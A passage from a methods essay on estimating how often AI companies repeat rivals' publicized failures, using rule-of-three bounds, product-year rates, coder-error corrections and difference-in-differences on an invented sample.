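A single company can also dominate the result. *X.js* (2026) examines security advisories for software packages and counts a recurrence when a package has another flaw of a type that its developers had already patched. Recurrences rose from 14 percent of advisories in 2025 to 45 percent in 2026. One package, openclaw, accounted for 50 of the 125 recurrences in 2026. Without it, the share would have been 34 percent, still a large increase. A team studying rivals can check for this by recalculating the rate without each company in turn, and then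 without each failure.

### What a clean record proves

When no rival repeats a failure, the observed rate is zero, but the true rate could still be high. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give a formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. With n exposed rivals in place of n patients, the 95 percent upper limit on the repetition rate is

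1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For five exposed rivals, the limit is 45 percent. If that were the true rate, all five would avoid the failure about 5 percent of the time (0.55⁵), assuming they are independent.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a simpler rule. For samples of more than 30, the upper limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

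| Exposed rivals, none of which repeated the failure | Exact upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

A team would need 11 exposed rivals with clean records to show that the rate is below 25 percent, and 29 to show that it is below 10 percent. Few AI markets have that many comparable companies, so a team can rarely prove that the rate is low from one failure. It can do so by combining many failures, if it corrects for related pairs.

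Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all avoided the narrowly defined Sydney failure in 2023 and early 2024. Zero repeats among five companies is compatible with a repetition rate as high as 45 percent. That limit should be even higher because the five companies saw the same headlines, so they count as fewer than five independent tests.

The formula also assumes that someone would have noticed every repeat. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for a side effect, how many patients they studied and for how long. If checks on five rivals would catch only half of all repeats, the upper limit doubles to 90 percent. The press would probably have reported another Sydney, so 45 percent is the more reasonable starting point for that failure. For a less visible failure, such as an error in a training process, 90 percent may be closer to the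 right limit.

The 45 percent figure is an upper limit, not an estimate of the rate, so it does not mean that nearly half of rivals probably repeat the failure. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that using 3/n to assign frequencies to drug side effects can make some that nobody observed in trials look more common than they are.

### Correcting for unequal follow-up

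The 25 percent rate treats eight months without a failure the same as two years. Counting product-years corrects this. One product watched for one year is one product-year, and so are two products watched for six months each.

Suppose the team in the invented sample watched 30 of the 45 avoidances for the full two years. It watched the other 15 for only eight months, because those products launched late or their owners withdrew them. For the 15 repeats, the team stopped counting time when the failure began, after eight months on average. The total is 60 + 10 + 10 = 80 product-years, so the rate is 15/80, or about 19 repeats per 100 product-years.

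At a rate of 0.1875 per year, 31 percent of products would repeat a failure within two years (1 − e^(−0.1875 × 2)). The simple rate of 25 percent was too low because it treated 15 briefly watched products as if they had been watched for the full period.

Rates per rival and rates per product-year also need different probability calculations. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends the binomial distribution when the denominator is patients and the Poisson distribution when it is patient-years. Here, rivals correspond to patients and product-years to patient-years. If no repeats were observed, the Poisson upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of product-years. Five rivals watched for eight months each provide 3.3 product-years, so the limit is about 0.9 repeats per product-year.

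This method assumes a constant risk over time, which may be wrong if companies are careful for a few months after a scandal and then relax. It also gives a chatbot with a thousand users the same weight as one with a hundred million. When a failure depends on how much people use a product, it is better to divide by the number of conversations or miles driven, if the companies publish those figures.

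### Allowing for coding errors

Mistakes by coders do not cancel out, even if they are equally common in both directions. Suppose the coders label 10 percent of true repeats as avoidances and 10 percent of true avoidances as repeats. If p is the true rate, the observed rate is

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)

An observed rate of 25 percent then implies a true rate of about 19 percent. The true rate is lower because avoidances are more common than repeats, so more of them are mislabeled. If 20 percent of each group were mislabeled, the true rate would be only 8 percent.

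Coders working from the same incomplete evidence may mostly disagree about whether to give a definite answer. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had two AI models code whether 30 failures had recurred, and their agreement was moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.56). In every disagreement, one model answered "unknown" and the other cited concrete evidence. The models agreed on all 11 cases in which both gave a definite answer. Errors of this type mainly change the number of unknowns, and therefore the distance between the bounds.

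Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, recommend a kappa above 0.75 for coding how automated the systems in incident databases are. That threshold may be unrealistic for coding five outcomes from patchy evidence. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, reports that its coding of how the AI systems failed fell short of the usual reliability threshold, and treats every finding that relies on those codes as provisional.

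Bounds can also account for contested cases. Kumar and colleagues flagged 113 records in which it was debatable who or what had acted. Of the records in which they judged that the AI agent had acted, 33 percent involved actual harm. Assigning all the contested records so as to lower that share as much as possible gave 27 percent, and assigning them to raise it as much as possible gave 42 percent. If the coders of the invented sample disputed 6 of the repeats and 6 of the avoidances, counting all 12 as avoidances would give 9 repeats out of 60, or 15 percent, and counting all 12 as repeats would give 21 out of 60, or 35 percent.

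### Telling a low rate from learning

A low repetition rate does not show that rivals learned anything, because they might have avoided most of the failures without a warning. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested this by giving a newer AI model tasks that had once gone wrong, running each task three times with the later fix and three times without it. The model finished four of the five tasks. In three of those, the old failure never occurred, with or without the fix.

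Someone who looked only at the runs with the fix might have credited the fix for the good results. Three clean runs are weak evidence, since the upper limit on the failure rate is still 63 percent. Companies are harder to test, because nobody can rerun 2023 without the news about Sydney. A study of whether companies learn from rivals' failures therefore needs a comparison that suggests what they would have done without the warning.

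One comparison is between the rates before and after disclosure. In the invented sample, 10 failures had begun at rivals before the original failure became public. If the team has records of 100 product-years from that earlier period, the rate would be 10 per 100 product-years before disclosure and 19 afterwards, as if the warnings had nearly doubled the failure rate.

A more likely explanation is that people looked harder after the disclosure. A failure that began and ended unnoticed before then may never have been recorded. *X.js* suggests that a surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws may partly explain the rise in recurrences, and that more AI-assisted programming might be another cause. Products may also have gained new functions that could fail.

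A fall in the rate would also be ambiguous, because the technology may have improved for other reasons or outside pressure may have forced companies to change. *No Firm Is an Island* describes how, after a serious failure at one organization, bodies that oversee or influence the whole field draw their own lessons and press the others to act. If a regulator requires a precaution, the rate could fall even at companies that paid no attention to the original failure.

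The other comparison is between publicized and unpublicized failures. Every original failure in the invented sample is public, but some received far more attention than others, so the table compares the 20 with the most news coverage in their first 30 days to the 20 with the least.

| | 20 most publicized failures | 20 least publicized failures |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats | 6 | 9 |
| Avoidances | 30 | 15 |
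| Unknown | 9 | 21 |
| Rate among known outcomes | 17% | 38% |
| Bounds | 13–33% | 20–67% |
| Product-years after disclosure | 48 | 32 |
| Repeats per 100 product-years | 12.5 | 28 |

Rivals repeated the obscure failures 2.25 times as often as the publicized ones, as we would expect if they learned from the news. But the bounds overlap, so the two groups could have the same true rate, anywhere from 20 to 33 percent, or the publicized failures could have the higher one. The team would need to settle more of the 21 unknown pairs among the obscure failures before it could draw a conclusion.

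Publicized failures also tend to be more serious, and companies may work harder to prevent serious failures whether or not they make the news. Software vendors' responses to security flaws show the difficulty. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, found that disclosure made vendors 137 percent more likely to patch a flaw, but they also found that vendors patched severe flaws faster. A comparison that ignored severity could credit disclosure with some of its effect. (These vendors were fixing flaws in their own products, so the result does not show that they learned from rivals.)

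Search effort has the opposite effect, because reporters look harder for repeats of a famous failure, which raises its recorded rate and can hide learning. Engineers may also read about obscure failures in technical reports. Both groups of rivals would then have been warned, and the comparison would understate what they learned.

Srivastava and Sah describe a way to measure how strong a confounder would have to be to explain a difference between two groups. For a ratio R, the confounder must raise the probability of being in the group with more failures, and the probability of failing, by a factor of at least

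R + √(R(R − 1))

With R at 2.25, the factor is 3.9. If less serious failures were only twice as likely to be obscure and twice as likely to recur, severity alone could not explain the gap. But the formula does not account for missing outcomes, so the overlap between the bounds would still be a problem.

The team can combine the two comparisons, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose both groups had a rate of 10 per 100 product-years before disclosure, and the rate then rose by 2.5 for the publicized failures and by 18 for the obscure ones. Publicity would have prevented 18 − 2.5 = 15.5 repeats per 100 product-years, even though the rate for publicized failures went up. If better detection raised both rates equally, the subtraction removes its effect.

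That result depends on the assumption that the two rates would have changed by the same amount without the publicity. Manski calls this assumption questionable in general. It would fail here if companies were already improving protection against serious failures faster than against minor ones. The team could check whether the two rates had moved together for several years before the disclosures, but most AI products are too new for that.

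Older industries have longer records. *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* analyzes fatal accidents in American coal mining from 1983 to 2006 and finds that organizations learned how to prevent disasters from both their own experience and that of other organizations. To repeat that analysis for AI, researchers would need a long and fairly complete record of failures at each company, which does not yet exist even for automated vehicles, the best-documented case.
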